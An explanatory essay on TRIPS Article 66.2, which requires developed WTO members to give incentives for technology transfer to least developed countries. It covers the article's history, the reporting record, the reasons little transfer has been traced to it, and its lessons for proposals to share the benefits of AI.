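# TRIPS Article 66.2 on technology transfer as a precedent for sharing the benefits of AI

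## What does Article 66.2 require, and what was it given in exchange for?

Article 66.2 of the TRIPS Agreement obliges developed countries to give their companies and institutions incentives to transfer technology to the world's poorest countries. TRIPS, the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights, sets minimum standards for patents, copyright, trademarks and other intellectual property. It is part of the package of treaties that created the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the rules of trade between its member states, and every WTO member must accept it. Governments signed the package in 1994, and it took effect on 1 January 1995.

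Governments, companies and United Nations bodies now talk of sharing AI, or the wealth it produces, with countries that do not build it. Article 66.2 is a useful precedent for anyone drafting such a promise because it uses the binding word "shall", and for more than two decades developed members have had to report on it in writing. The WTO (2023) counted more than 350 reports and 20 annual reviews by the autumn of 2023. The TRIPS Council, the WTO body that oversees the agreement, held its latest review in November 2026, according to the WTO's *Members review LDC support, discuss public health and small business IP assistance* (2026). Moon (2008), in *Does TRIPS Art. 66.2 Encourage Technology Transfer to LDCs?*, suggested that this record could also help negotiators judge how credible similar offers are in other treaty talks, where one side promises technology in exchange for a concession.

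The beneficiaries are the least developed countries (LDCs), which the United Nations defines by income per head, "human assets" such as nutrition and schooling, and economic vulnerability. Laos left the list on 24 November 2026, leaving 43 countries on it (WTO 2026). Article 66.2 covers only the LDCs that belong to the WTO. In 2017, 36 of the 47 countries then on the list were members, according to *Least-developed countries, transfer of technology and the TRIPS Agreement* (Watal and Caminero 2018), a paper by two officials in the WTO's intellectual property division. There is no matching list of developed countries, and WTO members decide for themselves whether they count as developed.

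### The bargain

When a country starts to protect foreign patents, prices of the protected goods tend to rise early on, and local firms lose the freedom to copy them. Developing countries expected technology in return. Moon quotes the WTO's website as saying that they saw technology transfer as "part of the bargain" when they accepted rules on intellectual property. Article 7 of the treaty contains a version of this idea, that protecting intellectual property should contribute to innovation and the spread of technology, to the advantage of both those who produce knowledge and those who use it. Van Weelde, Wu and colleagues, in *Reflection on the implementation of Decision on Implementation of Article 66.2*, describe the agreement's provisions on technology transfer as an essential part of the balance that the negotiators were trying to strike.

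The poorest countries may have had little part in striking that balance. Analysts have usually held that developed countries, especially the United States and the European Union, imposed TRIPS on everyone else during the Uruguay Round, the trade talks that produced the WTO. Watal and Caminero think negotiators' own accounts have largely rebutted this, but they concede that LDCs were not active in the TRIPS talks, apart from Bangladesh, Tanzania and Zaire, which took some part in the early stages.

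In November 1989, before drafting of the legal text had begun, Bangladesh asked on behalf of the least developed countries (LDCs) for exemption from TRIPS obligations, technical help in preparing to meet them eventually, and provisions to improve access to technology and ensure its effective transfer. Watal and Caminero judge that the LDCs got most of this. Article 66.1 gave them the exemption for a limited but renewable period, and the request for technology became Article 66.2.

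A few weeks later, Brazil asked for a tougher provision that would oblige patent owners themselves to contribute to technology transfer in the country that granted the patent, through transparent and more favourable licensing. The treaty included no such duty. Watal and Caminero find this unsurprising, since the large developing countries were the ones whose laws the advocates of stronger protection wanted to change. They add that a country with a big market, such as China, can attract technology or even force its transfer, whether or not a treaty provides for it.

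So the bargain came out lopsided. The countries whose concessions were worth most got the aspirations of Article 7, while the binding clause went to countries with very little to trade. Moon offers a kinder explanation, that negotiators perhaps understood LDCs to have the most to lose from TRIPS. Both may be true. But the drafting history suggests that Article 66.2 was at least partly a cheap concession, made to countries that nobody needed to win over. (That is an inference from who asked for what and who got it; no negotiator is on record as putting it so.)

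### The wording

Article 66.2 is one sentence of 39 words, and it binds only developed members. They "shall provide incentives" to companies and institutions at home, with the aim of "promoting and encouraging technology transfer" to LDC members, so that those countries can "create a sound and viable technological base".

Watal and Caminero argue that "shall" makes the duty mandatory, where other provisions of TRIPS use "may" or "should", and that the absence of a time limit makes it a continuing one. They also note that the drafters linked the incentives to the technological base with "in order to", which possibly makes the incentives a means of creating that base, whereas "with a view to" would have expressed only a hope or an aim.

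Still, the duty is only to provide incentives. Governments need not transfer technology themselves or ensure that anyone else does. Suppose a government offers tax relief to any company that trains engineers in Malawi, and no company takes up the offer. On a literal reading, the government has met its obligation. Moon notes that one could also read the obligation as requiring the incentives to work effectively, in which case the unused tax relief would not satisfy it. No WTO case law settles which reading is correct.

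Governments have little technology to hand over because private firms hold most of it, as the EU pointed out in the TRIPS Council in 2003. Article 66.2 therefore places a legal duty on governments to create incentives for firms to transfer it. These incentives help create a technological base only if firms respond to them, the technology reaches people who can use it, and this happens often enough, but the duty does not extend to those later steps.

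The rest of the wording leaves governments considerable discretion. An incentive may well be a grant or a subsidy, which is odd because other WTO agreements try to reduce subsidies. The technology can be of any type and need not be under patent. TRIPS defines neither "incentive" nor "technology transfer".

### From Haiti's question to the 2003 decision

Nobody raised Article 66.2 in the TRIPS Council for more than two and a half years, until Bangladesh mentioned it in passing in September 1997, during a discussion of technical cooperation. Bangladesh got no immediate answer. The article first became a separate agenda item in December 1998, apparently as a result of negotiation. Watal and Caminero infer from the minutes that delegations tied it to another new item, on interim rules for patent applications. Haiti, the only LDC to speak, asked how developed members were implementing the article.

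New Zealand replied in writing first, followed by the United States, Japan, Australia, the European Communities (the EU's name in the WTO at the time), Switzerland, Norway and Canada. Their papers mostly described the work of aid agencies. When the WTO Secretariat summarised the papers in 2000, it could not distinguish LDCs from developing countries in general in most of the information.

Zambia's delegate, Edward Chisanga, who did more than anyone to turn the article into a reporting duty, objected to that summary. Zambia argued that an international obligation always takes effect through some identifiable law, regulation or policy, and that developed members should be able to point to theirs. The United States held that a member already in compliance when TRIPS began to apply had nothing more to do. The WTO has never resolved this dispute about additionality, which is whether a measure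 exists because of the obligation or would have existed anyway.

In November 2001, trade ministers meeting in Doha instructed the Council to "put in place a mechanism for ensuring the monitoring and full implementation" of the article. Developed members were to submit detailed reports by the end of 2002 and update them every year. Working out the mechanism took fifteen months. The LDC group, led by Uganda, wanted the reports to cover only incentives for firms and institutions that transfer technology to LDCs, and to leave out general development aid. It also wanted to know the terms of each transfer. The European Communities answered that this was impossible because nobody keeps a public list of the world's licensing agreements, know-how often passes informally or between branches of the same firm, and much of the information is a business secret.

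The Council adopted its decision by consensus on 19 February 2003. Developed members must submit a new detailed report every third year and an update in each year between, before the Council's last meeting of the year. As Watal and Caminero summarise the decision, a report has to contain the following, subject to the protection of confidential business information:

- an overview of the incentives regime, including any specific law, policy or regulation behind it;
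- the type of each incentive, and the agency or other body that offers it;
- the enterprises and institutions that are eligible for it;
- any information available on how the incentives function in practice.

For the last item, the decision's examples include statistics on how many eligible firms used an incentive, the type of technology they transferred and on what terms, the mode of transfer, the LDCs that received the technology, and how far the incentive was specific to LDCs. The item also covers any other information that would help assess the effect on a country's technological base.

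The LDCs thus got most of their questions into the text, and Watal and Caminero suppose that the LDCs were fairly satisfied. The decision requires reporting members to describe their own programmes, which they can always do. But the facts that would show whether any technology arrived come under "any information available", so a member that has not collected them can leave them out. The decision also provided for a review of the reporting arrangements after three years, which had still not taken place when Watal and Caminero finished their paper in late 2017.

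### What LDCs have given so far

The LDCs have not yet had to do most of what they agreed to in the exchange. Article 66.1, reproduced in IPPT's *Article 66*, exempts them from applying TRIPS, apart from Articles 3, 4 and 5, for an initial ten years. Those three articles are chiefly rules against discrimination between locals and foreigners or among foreigners. The Council "shall" extend the period when an LDC makes a properly reasoned request. It extended the exemption first to 2013 and then to July 2021. According to TWN, the Third World Network, the LDCs asked in October 2020 for the exemption to last as long as a country remains an LDC and for twelve years after that.

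Under the Council for TRIPS's *Extension of the Transition Period Under Article 66.1* (2021), the exemption instead runs until 1 July 2034 or until a country ceases to be an LDC, whichever comes first. A separate 2015 decision exempts LDCs from certain obligations on pharmaceutical products until 1 January 2033.

Many countries may graduate from LDC status before either date. The WTO counts eleven members on the path to graduation. Bangladesh was due to graduate on 24 November 2026, but the UN General Assembly has moved the date to 24 November 2029 and has also given Nepal three more years, according to Xinhua's *UN grants Bangladesh 3-year extension for LDC graduation* (2026). Under the wording of Article 66, a country loses both its exemption under Article 66.1 and its claim to incentives under Article 66.2 on the day it graduates. The WTO has separately agreed on a three-year transition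 period for graduates to adjust to its rules, though the 2021 decision on TRIPS contains no such allowance.

Nothing in Article 66.2 makes the incentives depend on whether an LDC protects patents, so the text does not support a developed country that argues it owes little because it has not yet received the concession it bargained for. If anything, patent protection depends on technological progress. Article 66.1 grants the exemption partly because LDCs need flexibility "to create a viable technological base", almost the same words that Article 66.2 uses for its goal. Zambia concluded in 2001 that if the incentives were not producing such a base, LDCs might be unable to apply TRIPS on time and would need longer. The Council's extensions of 2013 and 2021 repeat the phrase about a technological base, and the second also names the implementation of Article 66.2 among the steps that would support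 one. Read together, the two paragraphs come close to saying that technology should come first and patents afterwards.

The exemption itself may have attracted some technology. Watal and Caminero mention an Indian company that produced newer HIV medicines in Uganda after India had introduced patents on pharmaceuticals. However, that transfer came from a developing country and was not a result of Article 66.2.

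Other developing countries have had to apply TRIPS since their grace period ended in 2000, and Article 66.2 entitles them to nothing. Many of them now want the WTO to examine what they gained in return, according to *Towards a Development-Oriented TRIPS Review Under Article 71.1* (Syam, 2026), written for the South Centre, an intergovernmental body of developing countries. Article 71.1 requires the TRIPS Council to review how members have implemented the agreement. Brazil, Colombia, India and the African Group want that review to cover the agreement's effects on development, public health and technology transfer. The EU, the United States, Japan and others prefer to compare how each country applies the rules at home. This disagreement has stalled the review, so WTO members have never jointly assessed whether the bargain was worthwhile.

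### What sharing AI would mean

Proposals to share AI are more varied than Article 66.2. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, defines AI benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. Some advocates want faster growth in poorer countries, and some want those countries to have their own AI capabilities. Others want an exchange like the one behind TRIPS. Frontier AI states, the countries that host the developers of the most advanced general-purpose models (chiefly the United States and China), could offer access to AI's benefits on condition that recipients follow common safety rules.

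The report distinguishes three forms of sharing. One is sharing the resources for developing AI: computing power, data, skilled people, and information about how to train models. Clare, Manning and Dennis, who summarised the report under the same title, give the example of a pool of computing power that several states would fund together, as states do for particle physics at CERN. This form is nearest to Article 66.2 because it leaves the recipient better able to build things for itself.

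Another form is sharing access to finished AI systems, for instance through lower prices in poorer countries or export credit for buyers abroad. People there could then use the systems without being able to make or alter them. The last form is sharing financial proceeds. A company might pledge its profits above some threshold, a government might spend part of its extra tax revenue on development aid, or an international fund might buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends across borders.

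## What have developed countries reported doing?

The reports that developed members send to the TRIPS Council are the main evidence on how they have carried out Article 66.2. Moon was the first to count and compare what was in them. She reviewed every report from 1999 to 2007, a total of 56 documents from 21 countries and the European Communities.

Moon wanted to test for additionality, but governments' own accounts of their programmes don't show it directly. She therefore set out what she would expect to see in the reports if governments were complying in good faith. All developed members would report regularly. Their incentives would be for LDCs, particularly those in the WTO, and would concern technology and its transfer. Governments might also cite Article 66.2 as the reason for a new policy.

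### Moon's count

For each programme or policy, Moon recorded the target country, whether the activity was technical, whether it transferred skills, knowledge or technology, and how much money was involved, if the report gave a figure. She identified 292 distinct programmes and policies.

| Programmes and policies in the reports of 1999–2007 | Number | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| All | 292 | 100% |
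| For LDC members of the WTO | 90 | 31% |
| For LDC members of the WTO, and involving technology transfer | 64 | 22% |
| For any LDC, inside or outside the WTO | 116 | 40% |
| For any LDC, and involving technology transfer | 84 | 29% |

So only about one programme in five was both for the right countries and about technology transfer. Another large group, 31%, was for developing countries in general, and 6% was open to the whole world. (Moon's target groups overlap, since a programme that named both an LDC and a richer developing country went into both, so the shares do not add up to anything meaningful.)

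Some of what governments reported had little to do with LDCs. In 1999 Spain reported giving developing countries in Latin America a database of Spanish-language patents, though Moon counts no LDCs there. In 2002 Germany described an investment programme that would work in any developing country with a suitable legal framework, and said LDCs faced no special restrictions and got no special advantages under it. Moon thinks this misses the reason for singling out LDCs, which is that they were unlikely to get much technology through the market if they had to compete directly with middle-income countries.

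Other programmes did reach LDCs, but it is hard to identify the technology in them. Australia reported about $300 million of governance assistance to LDCs for 2006–07 without specifying which part of it, if any, was technological or involved a transfer. Ireland said that it was not involved in technology transfer, but argued that its aid for basic needs left developing countries better able to use the technology that other EU programmes offered. This argument has some merit, but by the same reasoning almost any aid would count towards Article 66.2.

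Moon's criteria were fairly broad. She counted scholarships in technical fields, venture capital, insurance for technology firms doing business in LDCs, and skilled volunteers posted abroad. She also counted support for primary education, which she concedes is arguably too remote from technology transfer, and accepted many governments' assertion that training in intellectual property contributes to it. Carlos Correa, whose 2007 analysis of a single year's reports she cites, required a credible relationship between the incentive and the outcome, and concluded that developed countries had generally failed to meet the obligation. Moon's figure of 64 would be lower under his standard.

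The 22% figure is a share of what governments chose to report, so it depends partly on how much irrelevant material they included. If Spain had left out its patent database and Australia its governance aid, the percentage would have risen without any more technology being transferred. The count of 64 programmes, about three for each of the 22 reporting members over nine years, is more informative.

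Even the figure of 64 could be too high or too low. Moon expected that any bias in the self-reports would overstate what governments had done, since they were describing their own compliance. But Watal and Caminero note that developed members always call their reports illustrative, and they found relevant programmes that the reports never mentioned, such as some run in LDCs by Finnfund, a Finnish investor in developing countries. A ministry may fill its report with general aid and still miss a relevant programme because nobody asked the agency that runs it.

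Moon's count also covers only the incentives that governments reported, so it does not show how much technology any LDC received. The funding figures do not show this either, because only about half the programmes came with figures, and these often covered an entire aid programme. In 2005, for instance, the EU reported that €3.9 billion was available for private investment through the European Investment Bank, but did not indicate how much might go to technology projects in LDCs. Moon did not attempt to total the funding.

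Moon found almost no evidence that Article 66.2 had led governments to create new incentives for technology transfer. Governments mostly didn't identify new incentives in their reports, and many of the activities they listed were ordinary development aid. Only Sweden claimed a direct link between the article and a particular programme. These findings don't prove that the article produced no new incentives, because Moon had no baseline against which to measure change and, as she acknowledges, a government can comply without mentioning the article.

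### Who reports

No member reported in every one of the nine years Moon studied, and a third of those that reported did so four times or fewer. Of the 30 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, 21 had sent at least one report. Of the 60 countries the World Bank listed as high-income, only about a third had. Five of the 22 reporting members had defined technology transfer.

Reporting has been steadier since the Council's 2003 decision, at least among a core of members. Canada, the EU, Japan, Norway, Switzerland and the United States reported every year from 2003 to 2025, and New Zealand missed only one year, according to the WTO's *Annual Report on Notifications and Other Information Flows* (2026). The gaps Moon found for these countries must therefore date from before 2003 or come from late filing, because the WTO counts a report under the year it was meant for.

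Outside that core, members report less regularly. Watal and Caminero calculated that the Council would have received 490 reports if every developed member had reported every year from 2003 to 2016. It received 239, though a later passage in their paper puts the number at 221. The shortfall is mostly within the EU, which sends a joint report and attaches whatever its member states contribute separately. Those states made 135 of a possible 364 contributions. Excluding those contributions, the Council received 104 of a possible 126 reports. Iceland, which has never sent one, accounts for 14 of the 22 missing.

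Researchers disagree about how much a missing report matters. Moon assumed that countries that never reported had adopted no policies to comply with the article. Watal and Caminero are more lenient, reasoning that a government may well have offered incentives without reporting them. They add that a government that does report has not necessarily met the obligation. The more lenient reading seems fairer for EU countries, since some may have had no national programmes to add to the EU's own.

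In 2025 only 13 members reported, the lowest number in any year since 2003. The WTO gives an average of 16.6 and a high of 21, counting separate contributions by EU countries. The only EU countries to contribute separately in 2025 were Austria, Germany, Ireland and Spain. France and Sweden, which appear to have reported every year from 2003 to 2016, did not. This doesn't necessarily mean they have cut anything, because the WTO's figures don't separately identify what each country puts into EU-wide programmes, but it makes the reports less useful for checking whether they have.

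### Fuller reports

The reports have improved. Moon credited the 2003 decision with getting governments to provide more detail, and noted that in 2007 the United States had tried to confine its report to incentives specifically for LDC members. But in her 2011 update, *Meaningful Technology Transfer to LDCs*, she again found little evidence that the article had led to significant incentives beyond business as usual. She also concluded that the reporting system did not work for monitoring the obligation.

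Developed countries submitted about eighty reports and amendments between 2004 and 2010. In *Assessing Reporting Obligations under TRIPS Article 66.2*, Hans Henrik Lidgard, a legal scholar at Lund University, looked in the reports for cases in which a government had given its own companies an incentive to pass on the means of production: blueprints, machinery, manuals, quality control, know-how and access to intellectual property. He found no such case in Australia's 2010 report, which listed general aid and technical assistance, or in Japan's, which was mainly about training government officials. The EU's 103-page report from 2009 didn't mention incentives for European companies in its account of the EU's own activities.

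The reports of individual countries include some examples of technology transfer. Norway's state investment fund and a Norwegian power company built a 13-megawatt hydropower plant at Bugoye in Uganda, which supplied 7% of the country's electricity needs. The company trained the plant's technical staff in Norway and gave them back-up support. Denmark ran a scheme that paired Danish firms with firms in developing countries, and one of the pairs set up a software company in Bangladesh to hire and train local programmers. In Nepal, a German company trained farmers and processors to produce organic tea to international standards, under a scheme that required the private partner to pay half the cost.

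These examples are close to what one would expect from reading Article 66.2. A firm in a developed country gets help from its government, and people in an LDC learn to do something new. But the schemes behind them were mostly open to developing countries in general. The Danish scheme had also helped a publisher in Ghana, which is not an LDC, and Spain was still reporting on business cooperation in Latin America, with 36 approved projects and a budget of €42.9 million in 2008. Canada's 2010 report, which Lidgard considered a substantial improvement on its earlier ones, included a bamboo housing project in Uganda and Kenya for which China and India supplied the technology and training. The project gave no incentive to a Canadian enterprise. Lidgard concluded that the reports had become more sophisticated but that none of them measured the technology transferred as a result of an incentive.

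The LDCs kept asking for reports that were easier to use. At their request, the WTO Secretariat has held workshops since 2008 at which developed members present their programmes and answer questions. In 2011 the LDC group proposed a standard table with fourteen headings, including the type of technology, the budget, the duration and the outcomes or impact. Some developed members doubted that such a rigid format would be useful. But Watal and Caminero found that by 2016 Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Switzerland and the EU were largely following it, while Norway and the United States kept to their own formats.

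The number of LDC members of the WTO that developed members named as beneficiaries also rose, from 27 in 2003 to 35 in 2016. Seven LDCs joined the WTO in between and were still LDCs in 2016, which could account for most of the rise. Watal and Caminero warn that their counts include the same project several times if a government reported it in several years. Mozambique was mentioned most often, in 135 reports, but a single long-running project could lead to a country being mentioned every year.

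In Watal and Caminero's breakdown by field, water and the environment formed the largest group of programmes in 2016, followed by public health, intellectual property, agriculture and food, energy, and education. Some entries still had no obvious connection with technology. Under "other", for example, they list an EU project to consolidate the electoral process in Zambia, similar to the governance aid Australia had reported a decade earlier.

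In 2016, developed countries reported programmes in information technology, the field nearest to AI, in what Watal and Caminero call "much smaller numbers" than in the leading fields. Van Weelde and colleagues sorted 708 programmes from the 2018 to 2020 reports into seven categories, including information technology. The LDCs they surveyed listed information and communication technology as one of four priorities, along with agriculture and food, environment and climate change, and public health. Eighteen LDCs answered the survey, according to the WTO, and more of them valued joint research and development with government funding than any other kind of incentive that governments had reported.

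The WTO's figure for 2018 to 2020 is higher, at more than 754 programmes, probably because it also includes fields such as construction, transport and mining. Both figures exceed Moon's 292 programmes over nine years, but Moon counted each programme once and then tested whether it was for LDCs and involved a transfer. Sorting programmes by field tests neither, and three of the seven categories that van Weelde and colleagues used are intellectual property; business, trade and finance; and education and social sciences. Some programmes in those categories may well pass on technology, but the total does not show how many.

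Fuller reporting is not evidence of more technology transfer, because a government can describe forty existing programmes where it used to describe ten without transferring anything more. Showing an increase would require finding out what people in the receiving countries got and what they could do with it afterwards. As of late 2017, no LDC had presented the Council or the workshops with an assessment of that kind. Watal and Caminero accept that, at worst, Article 66.2 may only have made existing incentives more transparent.

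### The review of November 2026

In 2026, WTO members were still discussing what the reports should include. In April the TRIPS Council returned to the reports it had reviewed the previous November, following a workshop on technology transfer, according to the WTO's *TRIPS Council considers technology transfer, digitalization and non-violation complaints* (2026). It also discussed a proposal from the G-90, a coalition of African, Caribbean, Pacific and least developed countries, for a voluntary, non-binding list illustrating the incentives that governments might report. The WTO's General Council had asked the TRIPS Council in October 2000 to consider drawing up such a list.

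The latest annual review took place at the Council's meeting of 12–13 November 2026. According to the WTO, the programmes that members highlighted included knowledge-sharing platforms, practical training for LDCs in workshops on intellectual property, and projects on cybersecurity, digital health records and fish farming. Some of these involve digital technology, but a few highlights don't show what share of all the programmes do. Nor does the description show whether a project to digitise health records would leave a health ministry with staff who can maintain and adapt the system or with software that only the supplier understands.

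At the same meeting the Secretariat presented a new function in e-TRIPS, the WTO's online system for intellectual property documents, that lets users search and filter the detailed reports on technology transfer. All the reports for 2025 had come in through this system. LDC delegations, which have few staff and have struggled with the volume of reports, should find it easier to look up what developed countries say they are doing for them. A researcher could also repeat Moon's count with much less work. The results of the programmes will be harder to find, because the function searches only what governments have reported.

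## Why has so little technology transfer been traced to the obligation?

Article 66.2 seems to have led governments to create few new incentives, and nobody has measured how much technology the existing incentives brought to LDCs. Diplomats, WTO officials and researchers have blamed the article's vague wording, donors' discretion, private ownership of technology, the lack of any check or penalty, and weak capacity in the LDCs.

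### Undefined terms

LDCs have long complained that it is unclear what counts as an incentive. In February 2018 Cambodia sent the TRIPS Council the LDC Group's *Proposal on the Implementation of Article 66.2*. The group said that many reported programmes still had recipients outside the LDCs, and that those that did name LDCs did not result in a transfer. It asked the Council to decide that developed members should report only incentives for transfer to LDCs, and to agree on what "incentives to enterprises and institutions" means.

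Developed members define technology transfer differently. In Watal and Caminero's comparison, New Zealand has the fullest definition, covering equipment, skills, designs and blueprints, and the production arrangements in which people use them. The EU includes any means by which companies, individuals or organisations acquire technology or know-how from others. Canada counts intellectual property embedded in goods and services, and considers some overlap with technical assistance inevitable. Norway and the United States list their programmes without giving a clear definition.

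Japan counts support for the business environment, including stronger protection of intellectual property, toward the obligation, and has reported many courses training officials in intellectual property. LDCs object that such courses belong under Article 67, a separate duty to help poorer members with intellectual property. Japan, the United States and others answer that the courses make technology transfer more likely, which would make help with applying patent rules part of what LDCs get in return for accepting them.

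Better definitions might still have changed little, because some governments already knew what a strong incentive would look like. At an early Council meeting, Australia's delegate said that giving money to enterprises counted as an incentive and was possibly one of the most effective. Canada's list of incentives includes loans, insurance and tax relief.

The LDCs also did less than they could have to define the terms. By April 2001 they had not prepared the illustrative list of incentives they had promised, and they submitted one only in 2018. In their own 2011 reporting table, they requested the title of each "project/programme" rather than the incentive. In April 2026, participants in a two-day WTO workshop were still discussing the nature of the incentives that members report. The vague wording lets weak measures pass as compliance, but it doesn't explain why governments chose weak measures.

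### Who decides what counts

*Rethinking the incentive-based approach to technology transfer in Article 66.2* (*Intellectual Property Quarterly*, 2024) blames donors' discretion. Drawing on the Council's minutes and developed countries' reports from 1999 to 2020, it argues that developed countries alone interpret the obligation and choose how to meet it, while LDCs have to accept what they are offered, even if it is inadequate. It also argues that only LDCs can say which technologies they need.

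The early Council debates support this. In 2000 Australia defended a flexible approach by citing Article 1.1 of TRIPS, which leaves members some freedom in how they implement the agreement. A year later Zambia asked how LDCs could influence the fields in which each incentive transferred technology. The WTO Secretariat did not survey LDCs' needs until 2021.

That survey, which van Weelde and colleagues report, is the best evidence that LDCs now have some say. The WTO Secretariat drew up the questionnaire with the LDC Group so that developed countries could match their programmes to each LDC's priorities. About half of the LDCs in the WTO answered. They named fields such as manufacturing, transport and mining, in addition to the four priorities that LDCs share. Other bodies, including the UN's Technology Bank for LDCs and the World Health Organization (WHO), also help LDCs assess their needs.

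The survey also suggests that donors' choice of fields matched LDCs' priorities more closely than the 2024 article implies. Three of the four shared priorities were already among the largest fields in the 2016 reports. The fourth, information technology, lagged well behind, and intellectual property, one of the three largest fields in 2016, is not among the priorities the WTO lists. The mismatch may lie more in the form of the help, since LDCs most valued joint research that governments sponsor and fund, while much of what governments reported was training and general aid.

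The survey consulted LDCs but did not give them the power to decide. Answering was voluntary, and no donor has to act on the answers. LDCs have also made limited use of the influence they have. Watal and Caminero report that a US delegate told the Council in 2002 that no LDC had sent questions or comments on his country's reports. In 2003, after Bangladesh said that the reports did not meet the basic requirements, the United States asked what was wrong with its own reports and never got an answer. Watal and Caminero attribute this to the small size of LDC delegations. They want LDCs to check programmes on the ground, but hold that developed members are ultimately responsible, including for helping to pay for these checks.

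The 2024 paper proposes replacing the incentives with a financial mechanism and giving LDCs an active role in interpreting and implementing Article 66.2. Contributions to a fund would be much easier to count than incentives, but somebody would still have to persuade companies to share their know-how.

### Technology in private hands

Developed members usually answer, as the LDC Group's 2018 paper notes, that they cannot ensure the transfer of technology governed by private contracts and rights. This is a poor defence of weak incentives, since private ownership is the reason the article relies on incentives.

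The harder problem is that LDCs are small, poor markets. Suppose a company expects to lose $2 million by setting up a plant in Malawi. A tax break worth $200,000 will not persuade it to build the plant, though its home government can still report the tax break. An incentive leads to a transfer only if it is large enough to cover the expected loss, and doing that for many companies in many LDCs would be expensive.

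*Making intellectual property rights work for climate technology transfer and innovation* (Jee, Hötte and colleagues, 2024) fits this account. It draws on interviews with 20 experts, five each in Bangladesh, India, Kenya and South Africa, and concludes that patents did little to help or hinder the transfer of climate technology. A foreign entrepreneur in Bangladesh said that weak enforcement of intellectual property was unlikely to keep technology out if the business case was strong enough. This casts some doubt on the Japanese view that stronger protection is an effective way to promote transfer. The sample is small, though, and Bangladesh is the only LDC in it.

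Governments also have more leverage than the argument about private ownership implies, because they buy goods and services and fund research. The LDC Group asked the Council to discuss putting conditions on contracts that developed countries tender for work in LDCs. An aid agency commissioning a waterworks, for example, could favour the bidder that offers to train local engineers to run and repair it. The group also suggested royalties as an incentive for companies that transfer technology. A government that holds the rights to research it has funded can also license the results to LDCs itself.

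### No baseline and no penalty

Nobody has tested for additionality, meaning whether the obligation led countries to offer incentives they wouldn't have offered anyway. The United States and Zambia were arguing about this 25 years ago. A proper test would need a record of each country's incentives before 1995, which the reporting system doesn't provide.

Countries that have left the LDC list offer another possible test. The Maldives graduated in 2011 and Samoa in 2014, and both lost their claim to incentives under Article 66.2. If a donor's technology programmes there carried on unchanged, the article was probably not the reason for them. (If they stopped, the result would be harder to interpret, because graduates lose other benefits at the same time.)

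Little technology transfer has been traced to the obligation partly because nobody collected the information needed to trace it. But the missing information doesn't justify concluding that the article has had a large unnoticed effect. A government that had created a programme to comply would have had every reason to advertise it in its report, and in Moon's study only Sweden claimed such a link.

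A government that does nothing new also faces little risk of a formal complaint. An LDC could bring one under the WTO's dispute settlement system, but none appears to have done so under Article 66.2. Watal and Caminero knew of no relevant case law in 2017, and the only WTO complaint any LDC is known to have filed is the one Bangladesh brought in 2004 against Indian duties on batteries.

In an ordinary complaint, an LDC would have to show that a developed member had broken its obligation. That member could cite its annual report as evidence of its incentives, and Watal and Caminero think the presumption may favour a member whose reports no LDC has rejected. The LDC would then have to persuade the judges that the incentives must be new, aimed specifically at LDCs, or effective in practice, though the article states none of these requirements outright. Even winning might not help the LDC much,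 because the WTO's last resort is to let the winner restrict trade with the loser, and few exporters in Europe or the United States would notice the loss of an LDC's market.

Another type of case, the non-violation complaint, fits the LDCs' grievance better. The South Centre's *Analysis of Intellectual Property Issues Ahead of the WTO 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) explains that the complainant must show that another member's action, or some other situation, deprived it of a benefit it could expect from the agreement, but need not show that anyone broke a rule. An LDC could argue that technology was the benefit it expected, but without a baseline it would be difficult to establish how much it could reasonably have expected.

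TRIPS ruled out such complaints for its first five years, and members kept extending the ban until March 2026, when their ministers met without renewing it. According to the South Centre's *14th WTO Ministerial Conference (MC14)*, the complaints remain unavailable because TRIPS requires ministers to agree on their scope and procedure, and they never have. These complaints are the LDCs' most promising legal route, but many developing countries, including many of the LDCs' usual allies, want to keep the ban because they fear other members would use the complaints against lawful public health measures. Only the United States and Switzerland have expressed reservations about the ban.

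### Skills and institutions in LDCs

Some of the technology that companies offer may not become established in the receiving country because people there cannot use it. The EU made this argument in the Council in 2003, saying that some firms in LDCs lacked expertise, could not identify suppliers before signing contracts, and could not adapt technology to local conditions once they had it. Watal and Caminero urge LDCs to set their own priorities and increase their absorptive capacity, meaning their ability to use, adapt and build on the technology they receive.

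Several of the people Jee and colleagues interviewed would agree. Interviewees in Bangladesh mentioned a lack of local expertise in installing and maintaining climate technologies, and limited knowledge of what was available abroad. In Kenya, few people had the skills to reverse-engineer complex renewable energy equipment, which reduced foreign firms' risk of being copied, but the same shortage of skills made the equipment harder to adopt. The Kenyan interviewees also called the existing international schemes for technology transfer inadequate and ineffective, so they did not attribute the problem to local weakness alone.

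Moon's count suggests that governments have offered few generous incentives aimed at LDCs. Low absorptive capacity, such as a shortage of engineers in Malawi, cannot explain why a European ministry created no new incentive. It would be a convincing explanation for the lack of technology transfer if governments had offered such incentives, companies had taken them up, and the machines had then stood idle.

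LDCs' lack of skills and institutions is also an odd excuse, because the article's stated purpose is to help them create a technological base. The Norwegian investors in Uganda's Bugoye hydropower plant trained its technical staff to deal with the problem, and an Indian company produced modern HIV medicines there. Two successes prove little about LDCs in general, but they suggest that weak capacity makes transfer slower and more expensive without ruling it out. If so, a serious incentive also has to cover the cost of training.

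### Attempts at repair

Most proposed reforms concern reporting. Moon's 2011 update, for example, proposed a monitoring mechanism. Better monitoring would address the missing baseline and make it harder to pass off general aid as an incentive, but it would not make a small market more attractive to a company. The LDC Group's 2018 ideas about tenders and royalties came closer to addressing that problem, because they would have changed what companies stood to gain.

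The G-90 has since asked for less, proposing a voluntary list of incentives. According to the South Centre, some of the examples on it come from the list the LDCs submitted in 2018, such as tax exemptions for companies that transfer technology, extra points in government tenders and licences for publicly funded technology. Others come from what developed countries reported in 2024, including matching funds for private investors and support that depends on meeting measurable quality standards.

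The South Centre supports the proposal as a practical way to end a long deadlock. The list could well help officials who want ideas for doing more, but a government content with its present programmes could ignore it.

The General Council discussed this modest request in December 2025 but did not reach a decision. The WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference, held in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, ended without an overall declaration or agreement on its core priorities, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026). Ministers did adopt a decision on special treatment for developing countries under the WTO's rules on food safety and technical standards. According to TWN, the chair reported a "rich discussion" on technology transfer and encouraged members to continue it afterwards.

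The General Council took a decision in July on the G-90's proposals about technology transfer to LDCs under TRIPS, according to the WTO's *Members consider pragmatic approaches to talks on special and differential treatment* (2026). Members welcomed the decision at a November meeting, where the G-90 suggested turning next to its proposals on balance-of-payments measures and customs valuation.

### The same dispute in the Pandemic Agreement

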